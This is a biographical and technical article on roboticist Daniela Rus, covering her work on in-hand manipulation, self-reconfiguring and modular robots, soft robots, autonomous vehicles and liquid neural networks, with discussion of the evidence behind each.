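# Daniela Rus: career, research and public role, from Cornell to the directorship of MIT CSAIL

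## Who is Daniela Rus, and how did she get from Cornell to MIT?

Daniela Rus is a Romanian-American roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where she holds the Panasonic chair in computer science and has directed the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) since 2012. In 2023 she co-founded Liquid AI, which builds compact AI models. In July 2026 she received a technology prize from the Bavarian state government and the Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities. The selection committee cited her work on self-organizing groups of robots, soft robots, autonomous vehicles and AI inspired by the brain, according to *Daniela Rus receives Bavarian Minister-President's High-Tech Prize* (Gordon and Shipps, 2026).

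Rus describes her research as the science of autonomy, meaning a machine's ability to sense, decide and act in the physical world without step-by-step human control. In an interview with Beyer (2016), *The autonomous car as a driving partner*, she put it as a question: "how can machines operate without human input in the physical world?" Much of her early work concerned one part of that question, motion planning, which means computing a sequence of movements that takes a robot or an object from one position to another within physical limits. At Cornell University she planned motions for the fingers of a robot hand. At Dartmouth College she turned to self-reconfiguring robots, which are made of many units, and planned how those units could rearrange their own connections to change the robot's overall shape.

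### From Cluj-Napoca to Cornell

Rus was born in 1963 in Cluj-Napoca, Romania, and grew up under the dictatorship of Nicolae Ceaușescu. Her father, a computer scientist, emigrated in 1982 to join the University of Iowa, and she and her mother followed within a year, according to the IEEE Spectrum profile *MIT's AI Robotics Lab Director Is Building People-Centered Robots*. She earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and mathematics at Iowa in 1985.

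Toward the end of Rus's studies there, the Cornell computer scientist John Hopcroft came to give a talk. Hopcroft, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, was known for his work on algorithms. Rus has told the story several times, with small differences. In 2016 she told Beyer that Hopcroft had said many of the classical problems of computer science were solved and it was time for the "grand applications", including robotics. In Control Design's *Engelberger Award winner on super powers, autonomous cars & the future of robotics* (2017), she recalled a narrower claim about classical graph algorithms, which compute such things as the shortest route through a network. In the later IEEE Spectrum profile, Hopcroft's message was that classical computer science as a whole had been solved and that the next frontier was computation that interacts with the messy physical world.

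The 2017 wording is the most specific and may be the closest to what Hopcroft said, but every version is Rus's own memory of a talk some thirty years or more earlier. In every version, the lecture led her to introduce herself to Hopcroft afterward, follow him to Cornell, and write her doctorate under him. At Cornell she also met Bruce Donald, then an assistant professor there and later her colleague at Dartmouth, who she said "shared the way I think about robotics and solving problems."

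### Turning an object inside a robot hand

Her thesis, *Fine motion planning for dexterous manipulation* (1992), belongs to a branch of robotics that studies how mechanical hands can move the objects they hold. For example, a robot that has picked up a screw must first adjust it in its grip, then turn it many times without letting go. A revolving wrist can turn the screw about only one axis, so the fingers have to make the other movements.

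Rus (1991) solved the problem for flat objects with straight edges in *On Dexterous Rotations of Polygons*, a Cornell technical report from near the end of her doctorate. The problem is hard because the grip must stay secure at every instant while the points of contact slide along the object, and the object must be able to turn through any angle even though each finger soon reaches the end of an edge. The robot must also compute the movements quickly, and the method must tolerate errors in measurement and control.

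Rus starts with a triangle ABC held by three fingers, one on each edge. She assumes no friction, so a finger can push only at right angles to its edge. If the lines along which the fingers push meet at a single point, and the pushes surround that point instead of all coming from one side, the fingers can resist any force on the object. Roboticists call this property force closure, and Rus calls the meeting point, G, the center of grip.

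Her method, finger tracking, keeps two fingers still, P on edge AB and Q on edge AC, while the third pushes on BC and slides along it. Whenever the third finger's line of force misses the center of grip, the triangle turns until the lines of force from all three fingers meet again. The hand therefore controls the rotation by how far it slides the third finger.

School geometry makes this computable. The pushes at P and Q are perpendicular to their edges, so the angles APG and AQG are right angles, and A, P, G and Q all lie on one circle. The angle at A never changes and P and Q stay put, so corner A can only move along that circle. One number therefore describes the whole motion. If corner A moves through an arc of angle α, the triangle turns by α/2. The third finger also follows a circular arc, with a radius equal to the triangle's height measured from A and an angle equal to the triangle's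 turn. For a triangle six centimeters high, a turn of 30 degrees moves the finger along an arc of 6 × π/6, or about 3.1 centimeters.

One such step ends when a finger reaches a corner, and the fingers then swap roles for the next step. Rus preferred a version with a fourth, spare finger. It takes over the pushing, and one of the two fixed fingers lets go. The order of the fingers around the object never changes, which keeps them from colliding. She proved that a hand can turn any triangle as far as needed. Her proof constructs three steps that return the fingers to their starting grip, so the hand can repeat them forever.

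All this requires exact knowledge of the object and exact arithmetic, which no real robot has, so Rus replaced some of the calculation with sensing. The finger pushes until the object jams, a sensor or camera detects the jam, and the next finger takes over. This can rotate a triangle indefinitely if all its angles are below 90 degrees. It may fail for shapes with more edges, because a fixed finger can slide off the end of its edge before the object jams. To identify the shapes that work, Rus's test links pairs of edges between which the hand can safely pass the object, then looks for a closed loop of compatible links. Endless rotation by this method is possible exactly when such a loop exists. Finding all the pairs takes on the order of n log n operations for a convex polygon with n edges, and on the order of n² for other polygons.

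The report is purely theoretical, with flat objects and frictionless fingers. *In-hand dexterous manipulation of piecewise-smooth 3-D objects* (Rus, 1999) later extended finger tracking to solid objects, added a method for controlling the fingers continuously, and presented experimental data.

Rus completed her doctorate in 1992, the year given in her thesis record, the MacArthur Foundation's 2002 notice and MIT's 2003 announcement. IEEE Spectrum's later biography gives 1993.

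### An empty room at Dartmouth

Rus joined the Dartmouth faculty in 1994 and founded its robotics laboratory the same year. "When I came to Dartmouth, the robotics laboratory was an empty room," she told the student newspaper, The Dartmouth (*Prof. wins 'genius award'*, 2002). In 1995 she co-founded a second group, the Dartmouth Transportable Agents Laboratory. Transportable agents are programs that move from one computer to another while they run. By the time she left Dartmouth, more than 50 students, including undergraduates, had worked with her on research projects, according to MIT News (*MacArthur Fellow roboticist to join MIT*, May 2003).

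By her account, Rus got the idea for the robots she became known for from tennis balls. A former college player, she used to roll two of them around in her hand as she paced her office, and she wondered why they could not roll themselves. Electromagnets turned out to be too weak to lift them. The National Science Foundation, which had funded her work since 1996, told the story in *Proving That Shape-Shifting Robots Can Get a Move On* (2004) and described what followed as a decade of research. However, *A Two Dimensional Crystalline Atomic Unit Modular Self-reconfigurable Robot* (Vona, 1999), an undergraduate honors thesis that Rus supervised, dates the start of her laboratory's work on self-reconfiguring robots to the fall of 1997, less than a decade before the NSF article.

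Such robots are attractive because they are versatile. Engineers usually build a robot for one job in one setting, and it does badly elsewhere. A robot that can change shape might walk on six legs over rubble, then take the shape of a snake to get through a gap. If it carries spare units, it might also eject a broken part and replace it.

Her laboratory's first design was the Molecule. Its second, from the spring of 1998, was the Crystalline robot, or Crystal. It is made of units called Atoms, which are squares in the two-dimensional version and cubes in the three-dimensional one. An Atom can expand, contract, bond to a neighbor and release it. The Atom that Marsette Vona built measured four inches (10 centimeters) on a side when expanded and two inches when contracted. An Atom cannot travel alone, but a group can move by expanding and contracting in the right order.

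For example, suppose nine units form a block three wide and three high, and an extra unit, J, hangs below the left-hand column. The goal is to have the extra unit stick out at the top right. Suppose a unit can shorten in one direction at a time, as in the simulator Vona wrote.

```
start        finish

A B C        D A B C
D E F        G E F
G H I        J H I
J
```

1. D and G release their neighbors to the right and contract vertically, so that both fit in the space D used to fill. This pulls J up into G's old place, where it bonds to H.
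2. A releases D, and B releases E. A and B contract horizontally toward C, so that both fit in B's space. The top left corner is now empty.
3. D and G expand upward. D fills the empty corner and bonds to A, and G fills D's old place.
4. C releases F. A and B expand to the right and push C out of the block by one position. The units then bond to their new neighbors.

The robot has moved its bump from the bottom left to the top right without moving J there. J now sits in the bottom left corner, and C sticks out instead. Since all the units are identical, the swap makes no difference. In a robot whose units crawl over the surface, the move takes longer the bigger the robot is. Here it takes the same few operations in a solid block of any size, provided the motors are strong enough to push or pull a whole row. Vona notes that with weaker motors the units must advance a few at a time, like an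 inchworm, and the speed advantage may disappear.

Repeating such moves turns one shape into another. Vona and Rus wrote a program, the Melt-Grow planner, that works out the sequence of moves for a broad class of shapes in time that grows with the square of the number of units. They published the system in *Crystalline robots* (Rus and Vona, 2001). Demaine and co-authors later gave faster algorithms for the same type of robot, in which the number of rounds of simultaneous movement grows in proportion to the number of units rather than to its square.

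The National Science Foundation credited Rus with pioneering robots built from expanding cubes, but others deserve credit too. Vona attributes the concept to the Dartmouth group as a whole, says the graduate student Keith Kotay shaped the design from the start, and points to a Japanese team's 1993 patent for the general idea of a unit that shrinks. The Dartmouth group added a particular mechanism and new planning algorithms for it.

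The hardware was less developed than the geometry. Vona built two Atoms in the spring of 1999, using motors from a Lego set, for about $250 each in parts. In his first test, one Atom had to expand and latch on to the other, and it did so in most trials. In the second, the pair had to inch along a row of fixed connectors. Every trial failed at one of the two steps where an Atom had to latch on again after moving. The connectors tolerated a gap of about 1/32 of an inch, under a millimeter, but flexing in the joints and faces produced gaps of 1/8 to 3/16 of an inch. Vona called the test partly successful and blamed the failures on the connector's design.

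The laboratory's 3D printer made most of the structural parts, taking about 48 hours to produce one unit's worth. This is solid evidence for the IEEE Spectrum profile's claim that Rus took up 3D printing early as a way to build robots. The profile attributes this to a lack of traditional machine shops on campus, which cannot be quite right. Vona had to cut and drill the remaining parts in the machine shop at Dartmouth's engineering school, and he thanks its staff for teaching him to use their tools.

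By 2004 the laboratory could join nine Crystal units into one robot, and Rus had turned to the harder problem of controlling robots with thousands of parts. The Melt-Grow planner uses one central program to decide for every unit. For these larger robots, she wanted each unit to decide for itself from what it could detect nearby. She worked with the postdoctoral researcher Zach Butler and others to write sets of about a dozen local rules that let a robot flow over rough ground, build itself upward to get over an obstacle, or squeeze into a tunnel. The team proved by hand that a robot following the simpler rule sets would neither fall apart nor get stuck permanently, and developed automated methods to prove the same for the more complicated ones.

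These proofs concern idealized units. They hold for a physical robot only if each connector latches when the rules require it, and latching is where Vona's Atoms had failed. Even in an admiring account, the National Science Foundation conceded that the best shape-shifting robots of 2004 were "a long way from living up to that vision."

### The MacArthur Fellowship and the move to MIT

In September 2002 Rus, then 39, became one of 24 new MacArthur Fellows. The fellowship, which the press calls the "genius grant," brought her $500,000 over five years. Nobody can apply for it. According to the MacArthur Foundation (2002), anonymous nominators propose candidates, an anonymous committee of 12 narrows the list, and the winners may spend the money as they like. Rus was packing for a trip when the call came, and she mistook the caller for a telemarketer. She had no plan for the money, but said she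 hoped to find something "special and exciting, and possibly a little risky."

In its profile *Daniela Rus* (2002), the MacArthur Foundation praised her for devising algorithms that coordinate the units of a self-reconfiguring robot and for showing that the algorithms work in real machines. It suggested that such robots might be useful in the deep sea and on other planets. It also mentioned her research on distributed manipulation and on capturing and organizing information. The fellowship followed other early-career awards: a National Science Foundation grant for young faculty in 1996, a Sloan fellowship in 1998 and a Honda award in 1999.

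Eight months later, in May 2003, MIT announced that it had hired her as an associate professor in the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, starting in the 2003–04 academic year. Several of her former undergraduate assistants were already graduate students there, and Vona was about to return after working on a Mars mission.

Rus moved from Dartmouth to MIT in January 2004, halfway through the academic year. MIT had announced her appointment in 2003. A National Science Foundation article from September 2004 reports that she had moved "in January" after ten years as head of the Dartmouth laboratory. Rus and IEEE Spectrum have both given the year as 2003, while the Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities (2026), in the jury statement for her recent prize, gives 2004. *Daniela L. Rus*, the biography on the website of Gartner, where she is a board member, also gives 2004.

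Sources disagree about her rank at Dartmouth. Some later biographies call her a full professor there, but the MacArthur Foundation in 2002 and MIT News in 2003 both called her an associate professor, and MIT hired her at that level. Dartmouth could have promoted her in her last months, but the Bavarian jury statement lists only assistant and associate professor among her posts there. The same statement wrongly says she was MIT's Viterbi Professor from 2004. MIT CSAIL's *Rus Named Viterbi Professor* describes her as already director of the laboratory when she received that chair, so she was appointed in 2012 or later.

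The robotics group Rus had started in an empty room moved to MIT with her. It became the Distributed Robotics Laboratory, which she still leads.

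## What have her robots at MIT shown?

At MIT, Rus continued building robots that change shape and added machines that fold themselves, swim or drive. These projects share the idea that engineers should design a robot's body and software together. She told Beyer in 2016 that some tasks need a new body, while others need only new uses of an existing one. She was especially interested in groups of machines that can do together what none of them can do alone. This led her to look for a universal module, a kind of cell that could be used in many different robots. She also wanted a "robot compiler", her term for software that would turn a description of a robot's job into a finished one-off machine.

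A well-chosen body can reduce the amount of control a robot needs. Soft robots, which are built from flexible materials, rely on this principle. A rubber finger, for example, bends to fit whatever it presses against, so no program has to calculate the fit.

### Cubes that throw themselves

In 2011 John Romanishin, then an MIT senior, brought Rus a design for robotic cubes with no external moving parts. She told him, "That can't be done," but asked for a prototype, which changed her mind. MIT News reported this in *Surprisingly simple scheme for self-assembling robots* in 2013, when Romanishin, Rus and the postdoc Kyle Gilpin were about to present the cubes, called M-Blocks.

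Her doubt was reasonable. Researchers who write algorithms for self-reconfiguring robots often use a model in which a cube slides up the side of its neighbor and across the top without turning. The model keeps the algorithms simple but makes the hardware complicated. The Molecule, from Rus's Dartmouth years, needed 18 motors. Such robots can also stop and hold their position at any point in a move, which an M-Block can't do because it may be in the air for part of the move.

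To move, a cube spins up a flywheel to as much as 20,000 revolutions per minute. A belt then clamps around the wheel and stops it within milliseconds, transferring its angular momentum to the cube, which tips over one of its edges. *3D M-Blocks*, a 2015 paper by Romanishin, Gilpin and colleagues, describes an improved cube that is 5 centimeters wide and weighs 150 grams. Gravity resists the tipping with a torque of about 0.04 newton-meters. The flywheel and brake can deliver 2.6 newton-meters, about 70 times as much, but only for an instant. The surplus helps the cube break away from its neighbors' magnets and climb.

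Each edge of a cube holds two cylindrical magnets that are free to roll, so when two cubes meet, north poles turn to face south poles and any face can attach to any other. The edges are beveled, which leaves a small gap between the edge magnets of face-to-face cubes. As one cube starts to tip, the bevels touch and the magnets come closer, which strengthens the bond and turns the shared edge into a hinge. Smaller magnets on the faces then pull the cube into alignment as it lands.

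In *M-blocks* (2013), Romanishin, Gilpin and Rus described experiments with eight cubes, each able to pivot about only one axis. The 2015 version could pivot in either direction about three axes. Three sufficiently powerful flywheels would not fit, so the team put one flywheel in a core that rotates inside the cube, around a line between two opposite corners. Each third of a turn lines the flywheel up with a different axis. The estimated cost per cube fell from $250 to $130, and the cubes survived hundreds of moves and many falls of up to a meter. However, the magnets the team added to stop the core in the right place made it hard for a cube on its own to turn the core, and the whole cube tended to tip over instead.

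The number of cubes grew slowly. In 2013 the team was building 100 cubes, and Romanishin hoped that hundreds would one day assemble into a chair or a ladder. The 2015 paper reported four working cubes of the new type and many passive ones. By 2019 the team had 16, according to MIT News' *Self-transforming robot blocks jump, spin, flip, and identify each other*. Romanishin and his co-authors had added a barcode-like system that let each cube recognize which cube it was touching, and on which face.

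In one test, the blocks started in a random structure and had to form a line. Each block checked how it was connected to the others. If it was not yet in line, it picked a direction and rolled until it reached the end. Ninety percent of the blocks got into line. The fleet could also follow arrows and move toward light. These are simple tasks, and a line is about the easiest shape to form, but the blocks chose their own moves based on what they sensed, as Rus had wanted her larger robots at Dartmouth to do.

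### Boats that form a raft

Rus's group has since applied self-assembly to boats. *Self-reconfiguring modular robotic boats*, published in Nature Communications on July 9, 2026, describes FloatForm, a set of square boats 21 centimeters on a side. Its lead author is Wei Wang, a former MIT research scientist now at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. His co-authors are Alejandro Gonzalez-Garcia, Niklas Hagemann, Rus and the MIT urban planner Carlo Ratti, according to CSAIL's announcement, *Tiny robot boats build floating structures* (Gordon, 2026). The boats grew out of Roboat, a project that put full-size autonomous vessels on Amsterdam's canals. In a 2019 pool test, Roboat boats rearranged themselves from a straight line into an L, MIT News reported.

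Each boat works out its position using ultrasonic beacons and exchanges positions with its immediate neighbors. Four thrusters in an X pattern let it move in any direction and turn on the spot. Its top forward speed is 70 millimeters, or a third of its length, per second, according to Nandi (2026), in *Bio-Inspired Miniature Robot Boats Use Hybrid Control to Form Reconfigurable Aquatic Swarms*. Onboard feedback controllers keep correcting its forward motion, sideways motion and heading. Early prototypes tended to spin wildly at low speed because the thrusters were strong for such light hulls, so the team added fins, which increase drag and reduce the spinning.

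The latch sits entirely inside the hull. One motor at the center drives a folding structure that shrinks or expands in all directions at once. When the structure expands, it pushes permanent magnets outward on all four sides, and these can catch a neighboring boat across a gap of 10 to 15 centimeters. Shrinking it pulls the magnets back, and the boats separate. A gearbox holds the latch in either state with the motor off, so a raft of boats can stay together for hours without the latch using power.

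Vona's Atoms had difficulty latching at all, but the boats' magnets sometimes held so firmly that a boat had to twist itself free.

The team's planning method combines central control with local rules, two approaches Rus's group had tried separately on earlier robots. Each FloatForm boat steers toward the target shape, avoids collisions and handles disturbances on its own. A small central planner then assigns each boat its exact final place, because it is hard to produce a perfect grid with local methods. All the boats can therefore move at once, and the planning work for each boat depends on how many neighbors it has, not on the size of the swarm.

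The team tested eight boats in an indoor tank. The boats started at random positions, gathered into a target shape and latched together. On command they broke apart, formed a different shape, and drove across the pool as one vessel, with each boat providing thrust. A run took four to eight minutes. Across 10 trials, Gordon reports, the system finished without human help 90 percent of the time with four boats and 70 percent with eight. Some boats briefly lost track of their position, and others deadlocked while forming up. They often recovered without stopping the rest. A lost boat could rejoin the structure, and deadlocked boats could free themselves and try again.

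Ten trials are too few to show how quickly reliability falls as boats are added. The decline still matters because the team wants much larger swarms and has simulated up to 64 boats. If each boat had the same independent chance of causing a run to fail, the four-boat result would imply that 64 boats finish unaided about 19 percent of the time, and the eight-boat result about 6 percent. These are rough estimates, since real failures are unlikely to be that independent and better hardware would improve the odds. The simulations mainly test whether the planning scales, but the tank results suggest that reliability could be the harder problem.

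FloatForm's advance is clearer on water, where existing systems depended on a central computer, than on land. Gordon presents central control as the norm for self-assembling robots on water and elsewhere, but Nandi points to two earlier systems on land: the Kilobots, more than 1,000 small robots that formed flat shapes using only local rules, and the M-Blocks, which mixed local and central control.

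These boats are not yet ready for canals. Gonzalez-Garcia says they are too small to work in very disturbed water. Outdoors, they would need stronger latches, perhaps with mechanical locks, and GPS or cameras in place of the beacons. The bridges, markets and stages that Rus and her colleagues describe are proposals.

### A robot to swallow

Rus's group also used folding to make a robot small enough to swallow. Shuhei Miyashita led the work, with Steven Guitron, Rus and others, and they presented it in *Ingestible, Controllable, and Degradable Origami Robot for Patching Stomach Wounds* (2016). One purpose was to remove button batteries, which children sometimes swallow and which can burn the tissue they touch.

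The robot starts as a flat sheet with three layers. The outer layers are dried pig intestine, which is used for sausage casings, and the middle layer is a biodegradable plastic that shrinks when heated. As the plastic shrinks, slits in the outer layers determine where the sheet bends, and it folds itself into a small accordion shape. The team then compresses the robot and freezes it into a capsule of ice, which melts in the stomach so the robot can unfold.

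The robot has no motor or battery. An operator moves it by changing a magnetic field outside the body, which acts on a small magnet in one of the robot's folds. The robot grips the stomach wall by friction as it pushes forward, then slips free as its body flexes and its weight shifts. It also gets some thrust by pushing against the water around it. To remove a swallowed battery, the robot attaches to it with the magnet and drags it away, so that both can leave through the digestive tract. A second robot can then settle over the wound and release a drug.

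The team tested all this in a model stomach and esophagus, molded from silicone rubber with mechanical properties similar to those they had measured in a pig's stomach. They used water and lemon juice as stomach acid. The tests showed that an operator could steer the robot, pick up a battery and cover a simulated wound. They could not show how the robot would cope with a moving stomach full of food, or how a doctor would see where it was. The paper reports no trial in a living animal or a patient. In a much later profile of Rus, IEEE Spectrum still calls the battery-removing robot a prototype and describes drug delivery as work in progress.

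### A fish with a rubber tail

Robert Katzschmann, then a doctoral student, led the design of SoFi, a soft robotic fish, with Joseph DelPreto, Robert MacCurdy and Rus. Noisy, propeller-driven vehicles can disturb the animals that marine biologists want to film. The team hoped a quiet machine that moved like a fish could get closer.

SoFi's tail is silicone rubber with a hollow chamber on each side. A pump pushes water into one chamber, which swells and bends the tail the other way. The pump then reverses, the second chamber fills, and the tail swings back. The repeated swing drives the fish forward, and uneven filling makes it turn. The rubber shapes the wave that runs down the tail as it bends, so the tail needs no joints or hinges to do this. Small fins and a chamber of compressible air control the depth. A diver steers with a waterproof controller that sends commands as sound, since radio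 waves hardly travel through seawater.

*Exploration of underwater life with an acoustically controlled soft robotic fish* (Katzschmann and colleagues, 2018) describes trials of the robot, SoFi, on coral reefs in Fiji. SoFi swam at depths down to 18 meters, for up to about 40 minutes at a time. It averaged roughly 22 centimeters per second, about half its body length per second, and filmed fish at close range. The trials showed that a soft robot could work in open water with currents. Fish swam near SoFi, but the evidence about how they respond to it is weaker, because the trials did not compare their behavior around it with their behavior around a diver or an ordinary underwater vehicle. SoFi needed a diver nearby to guide it, and Katzschmann planned to have it follow real fish by camera.

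Rus later joined Project CETI, which studies how sperm whales communicate. In a 2024 study led by the MIT student Pratyusha Sharma, she and her colleagues found that the whales systematically combine rhythm, tempo and other features of their clicks, though nobody yet knows what the combinations mean.

### Golf carts, Toyota and the driverless car

Rus's work on vehicles began in easy conditions, with golf carts that drove themselves at low speed. Her colleagues on the project included MIT's Emilio Frazzoli and Marcelo Ang of the National University of Singapore. The carts had few sensors by the standards of self-driving cars. Rus told Beyer that they used two forward-facing laser scanners, one to work out where the cart was and one to detect obstacles. A camera detected pedestrians and other moving objects, more scanners covered the sides and rear, and motion and wheel sensors tracked the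 cart's own movement.

In a public trial led by Scott Pendleton, self-driving golf carts carried about 500 visitors around Singapore's Chinese and Japanese Gardens over six days. Riders could book a cart from any of ten stations (Pendleton and colleagues, *Autonomous golf cars for public trial of mobility-on-demand service*, 2015). Most riders liked the service. The trial showed that the system could run for long periods among pedestrians, but it was far too small to measure how often such a vehicle would hurt someone.

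The larger aim was a shared transport system. City bicycle schemes have to pay people to truck bikes from full stations to empty ones, but a self-driving vehicle could drive itself to the next passenger. Frazzoli later co-founded nuTonomy, which began a public trial of self-driving taxis in Singapore in August 2016, with an engineer on board to take over if needed. Rus later co-founded transport companies of her own.

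Rus worked with Toyota on cars that would still have a human driver. In 2015 the company announced $25 million for a research center at CSAIL, and the partners' goal was a car that would never be responsible for a collision. In the approach Rus called parallel autonomy, a person drives and the car steps in only to prevent a mistake, much as anti-lock brakes do. Her example was a driver who misjudges the speed of oncoming traffic while turning left.

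Wilko Schwarting and colleagues, including Rus, formulated this mathematically in *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles* (2017). Their program repeatedly predicts where nearby vehicles may go over the next few seconds, allowing for some uncertainty. It then looks for steering and acceleration that keep the car on the road and clear of the others while staying as close as possible to the driver's input. If that input is already safe, the program changes almost nothing. The method handled left turns across traffic and passing on busy streets, but only in simulation. A crash is still possible if another car does something the program has not allowed for.

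Rus's group has tried other ways for machines to detect people's intentions. Andres Salazar-Gomez of Boston University and DelPreto worked with her on a robot that corrected its choices when it detected the brain signal a person produces on noticing an error. IEEE Spectrum also mentions a smart glove that interprets sign language.

In the 2016 interview, Rus said that self-driving was "not solved" because perception and control programs were not smart or fast enough for heavy congestion and bad weather. She pointed to the erratic driving and silent hand signals of crowded cities. That was a fair description at the time. By 2026 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, including San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Its cars now handle much of the city traffic that she considered out of reach, but only in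 areas the company has chosen and mapped, and no one has yet built a car that can drive itself anywhere in any weather.

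## How do liquid neural networks work, and what became of them at Liquid AI?

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* finds food and steers toward comfortable temperatures with 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 connections. An artificial neural network that steers a car may have millions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. This contrast led Rus and her colleagues to think that a much smaller network might control a machine if each unit could do more. They called their design a liquid neural network.

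Ramin Hasani and Mathias Lechner, who both trained at the Vienna University of Technology (TU Wien), did most of the founding work. They conceived and carried out the best-known early study, a 2020 driving experiment. Rus helped with the design and supervised, along with Radu Grosu in Vienna and Thomas Henzinger of the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (IST Austria). Alexander Amini, then a doctoral student at MIT, worked on the data and the analysis.

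### A unit that changes its own speed

Liquid networks are recurrent networks, which keep an internal state that lets them take the past into account. They are usually compared with the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a 1997 design that updates its state in fixed steps and uses learned gates to control what it keeps and forgets. A liquid unit's state instead changes continuously, following a differential equation. *Liquid Time-constant Networks* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2020) describes this equation, which is loosely based on the behavior of nerve cells.

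Each unit has a state x, a number that plays the part of a nerve cell's voltage. Without any input, x leaks away toward zero at the rate x/τ, where τ (tau) is a time constant: the larger it is, the slower the leak. Input adds a second effect, f(A − x), which pulls x toward a value A with strength f. Adding the two gives the liquid equation:

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)x + fA

Here dx/dt is the rate at which the state changes. The values of τ and A for each unit are set during training and then stay fixed. The strength f keeps changing, because a small neural network recomputes it from the current input and the current states of the units.

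Because f multiplies x, the input affects both how fast the unit changes and where it settles. The unit approaches its resting value at the rate 1/τ + f. The reciprocal of that rate, τ/(1 + τf), is the effective time constant, the time the unit takes to close about 63 percent of the gap to its resting value. Setting dx/dt to zero gives the resting value, τfA/(1 + τf).

For example, suppose τ is 1 second, A is 1, and f is constant. A weak signal with f = 0.25 gives an effective time constant of 0.8 seconds and a resting value of 0.2. A strong signal with f = 4 shortens the time constant to 0.2 seconds and raises the resting value to 0.8. If the unit starts at zero, after 0.2 seconds it reaches 0.51 under the strong signal and 0.04 under the weak one. The network is called "liquid" because its time constant varies with the input. In an older type of continuous-time network, the input changes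 the resting value but the time constant stays at τ.

Hasani and colleagues proved that if f stays between zero and some maximum, the effective time constant never exceeds τ and the state stays within a range set by zero and the values of A. This is useful in a controller because a faulty sensor that sends huge numbers can't drive the state to infinity.

The drawback is computing time, because a computer has to solve the equation in small steps. The simplest method is badly inaccurate if the steps are too long. In the strong-signal example, a single one-second step would take the state from zero to 4, when the correct answer is 0.79. Hasani and colleagues designed a more stable solver, which gives 0.67 for the same step, but it still needs several steps for each new input.

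A year later, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues replaced the solver with a formula that approximates the solution directly (*Closed-form Continuous-time Neural Networks*, 2021). This version, called CfC, computes two candidate values for the state and blends them in proportions that depend on the input and the elapsed time. It runs much faster but is no longer the original equation.

In its first tests, the original liquid network did best on four of seven prediction tasks, including road traffic, where its squared error was 0.099 against 0.169 for the LSTM. The LSTM beat it on the other three, which were recognizing people's activities, reading handwritten digits pixel by pixel and predicting power use. Hasani and colleagues also warned that their network was not the obvious choice for learning long-term dependencies, in which something early in a sequence matters much later, and which are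 common in language. Even so, Hasani named language processing among the future uses when MIT announced the work in *"Liquid" machine-learning system adapts to changing conditions*.

### Nineteen neurons and a car

In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues used liquid units to keep a car in its lane. They wired the units sparsely in four layers, following the layout of the worm's nervous system, and called such a network a neural circuit policy (NCP). Their network had 19 neurons and 253 connections, and it turned 32 input features into a steering command.

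A separate convolutional network, the standard type for images, first reduces each camera picture to the 32 features that the 19 neurons receive. The team trained both parts together on many hours of human driving around Boston. The whole system had 75,000 trainable parameters, according to IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020). Most of them must belong to the image network, since the control part has so few connections. The system was still only one sixty-third the size of a rival convolutional network and made comparable errors, according to Synced's *MIT, TU Wien & IST Austria Brain-Based AI Self-Drives* (2020).

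The team compared the NCP with that convolutional network, an LSTM and an older continuous-time network. In a passive test, each network had to predict what a human driver had done in recorded footage, and the LSTM did best. When the networks then steered a real car with noise added to the camera images, the LSTM no longer drove properly, while the NCP coped well. The reversal makes sense because a network that is steering affects what the camera sees next, so small mistakes can build up, which cannot happen with recorded footage. However, the network chose only the steering angle, and the team presented it as one component of a larger driving system.

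### Finding a red chair

*Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks* (Chahine, Hasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a drone experiment that tested whether a skill learned in one place would carry over to another. A human pilot flew a drone toward objects in a wood in summer, fall and winter, and six types of network learned to imitate the flights from the camera images. Each network then had to fly the drone to a red camping chair about 10 meters away. A run succeeded if the drone got within two meters and kept the chair centered in view for 10 seconds.

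The team tested each network 40 times in each of four places: the original wood, a neighboring part of it, a lawn on the MIT campus, and a brick patio with other chairs as distractions. The success rates were as follows:

| Network | Original wood | Neighboring wood | Campus lawn | Brick patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC (liquid) | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
| NCP (liquid) | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
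| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| GRU-ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| TCN | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ODE-RNN and GRU-ODE combine ordinary recurrent networks with differential equations, and TCN applies convolutions over time. In the woods, the LSTM did almost as well as the liquid networks. On the patio, the LSTM succeeded in 11 of 40 runs, compared with 27 for CfC and 21 for the NCP. CfC also did best when the drone started farther away than in training. It reached the chair in nine of ten runs from 20 meters and two of ten from 30 meters, while the LSTM failed every time at both distances.

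Chahine and colleagues concluded that only liquid networks, in both their differential-equation and closed-form versions, showed this level of robustness. Their results support that conclusion more strongly for the closed-form version, CfC, than for the differential-equation version. On the campus lawn, the NCP, which uses the differential equation, succeeded 23 times and the LSTM 25 times, a difference that chance could easily produce. The inventors of the liquid networks ran the comparison themselves, and only against other networks small enough for a drone to carry.

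Rus's group has continued this work. In *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, Quach, Chahine and colleagues trained liquid networks entirely in a realistic simulation of an indoor flight, then used them to fly a real drone outdoors from one target to the next. MIT is offering the closed-form drone method for licensing under the title *Sparse Closed-form Liquid Neural Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Edge Robots*, and a US patent is pending.

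### How ordinary networks compare

Researchers outside the founding group have reported more mixed findings. Zong, Bierly and colleagues at Virginia Tech reviewed the literature in *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (2025) and found liquid networks promising for noisy data and unfamiliar conditions. But they called ordinary recurrent networks a cornerstone of the field, with mature tools and a long record of success, and named scaling up as the main problem for liquid networks.

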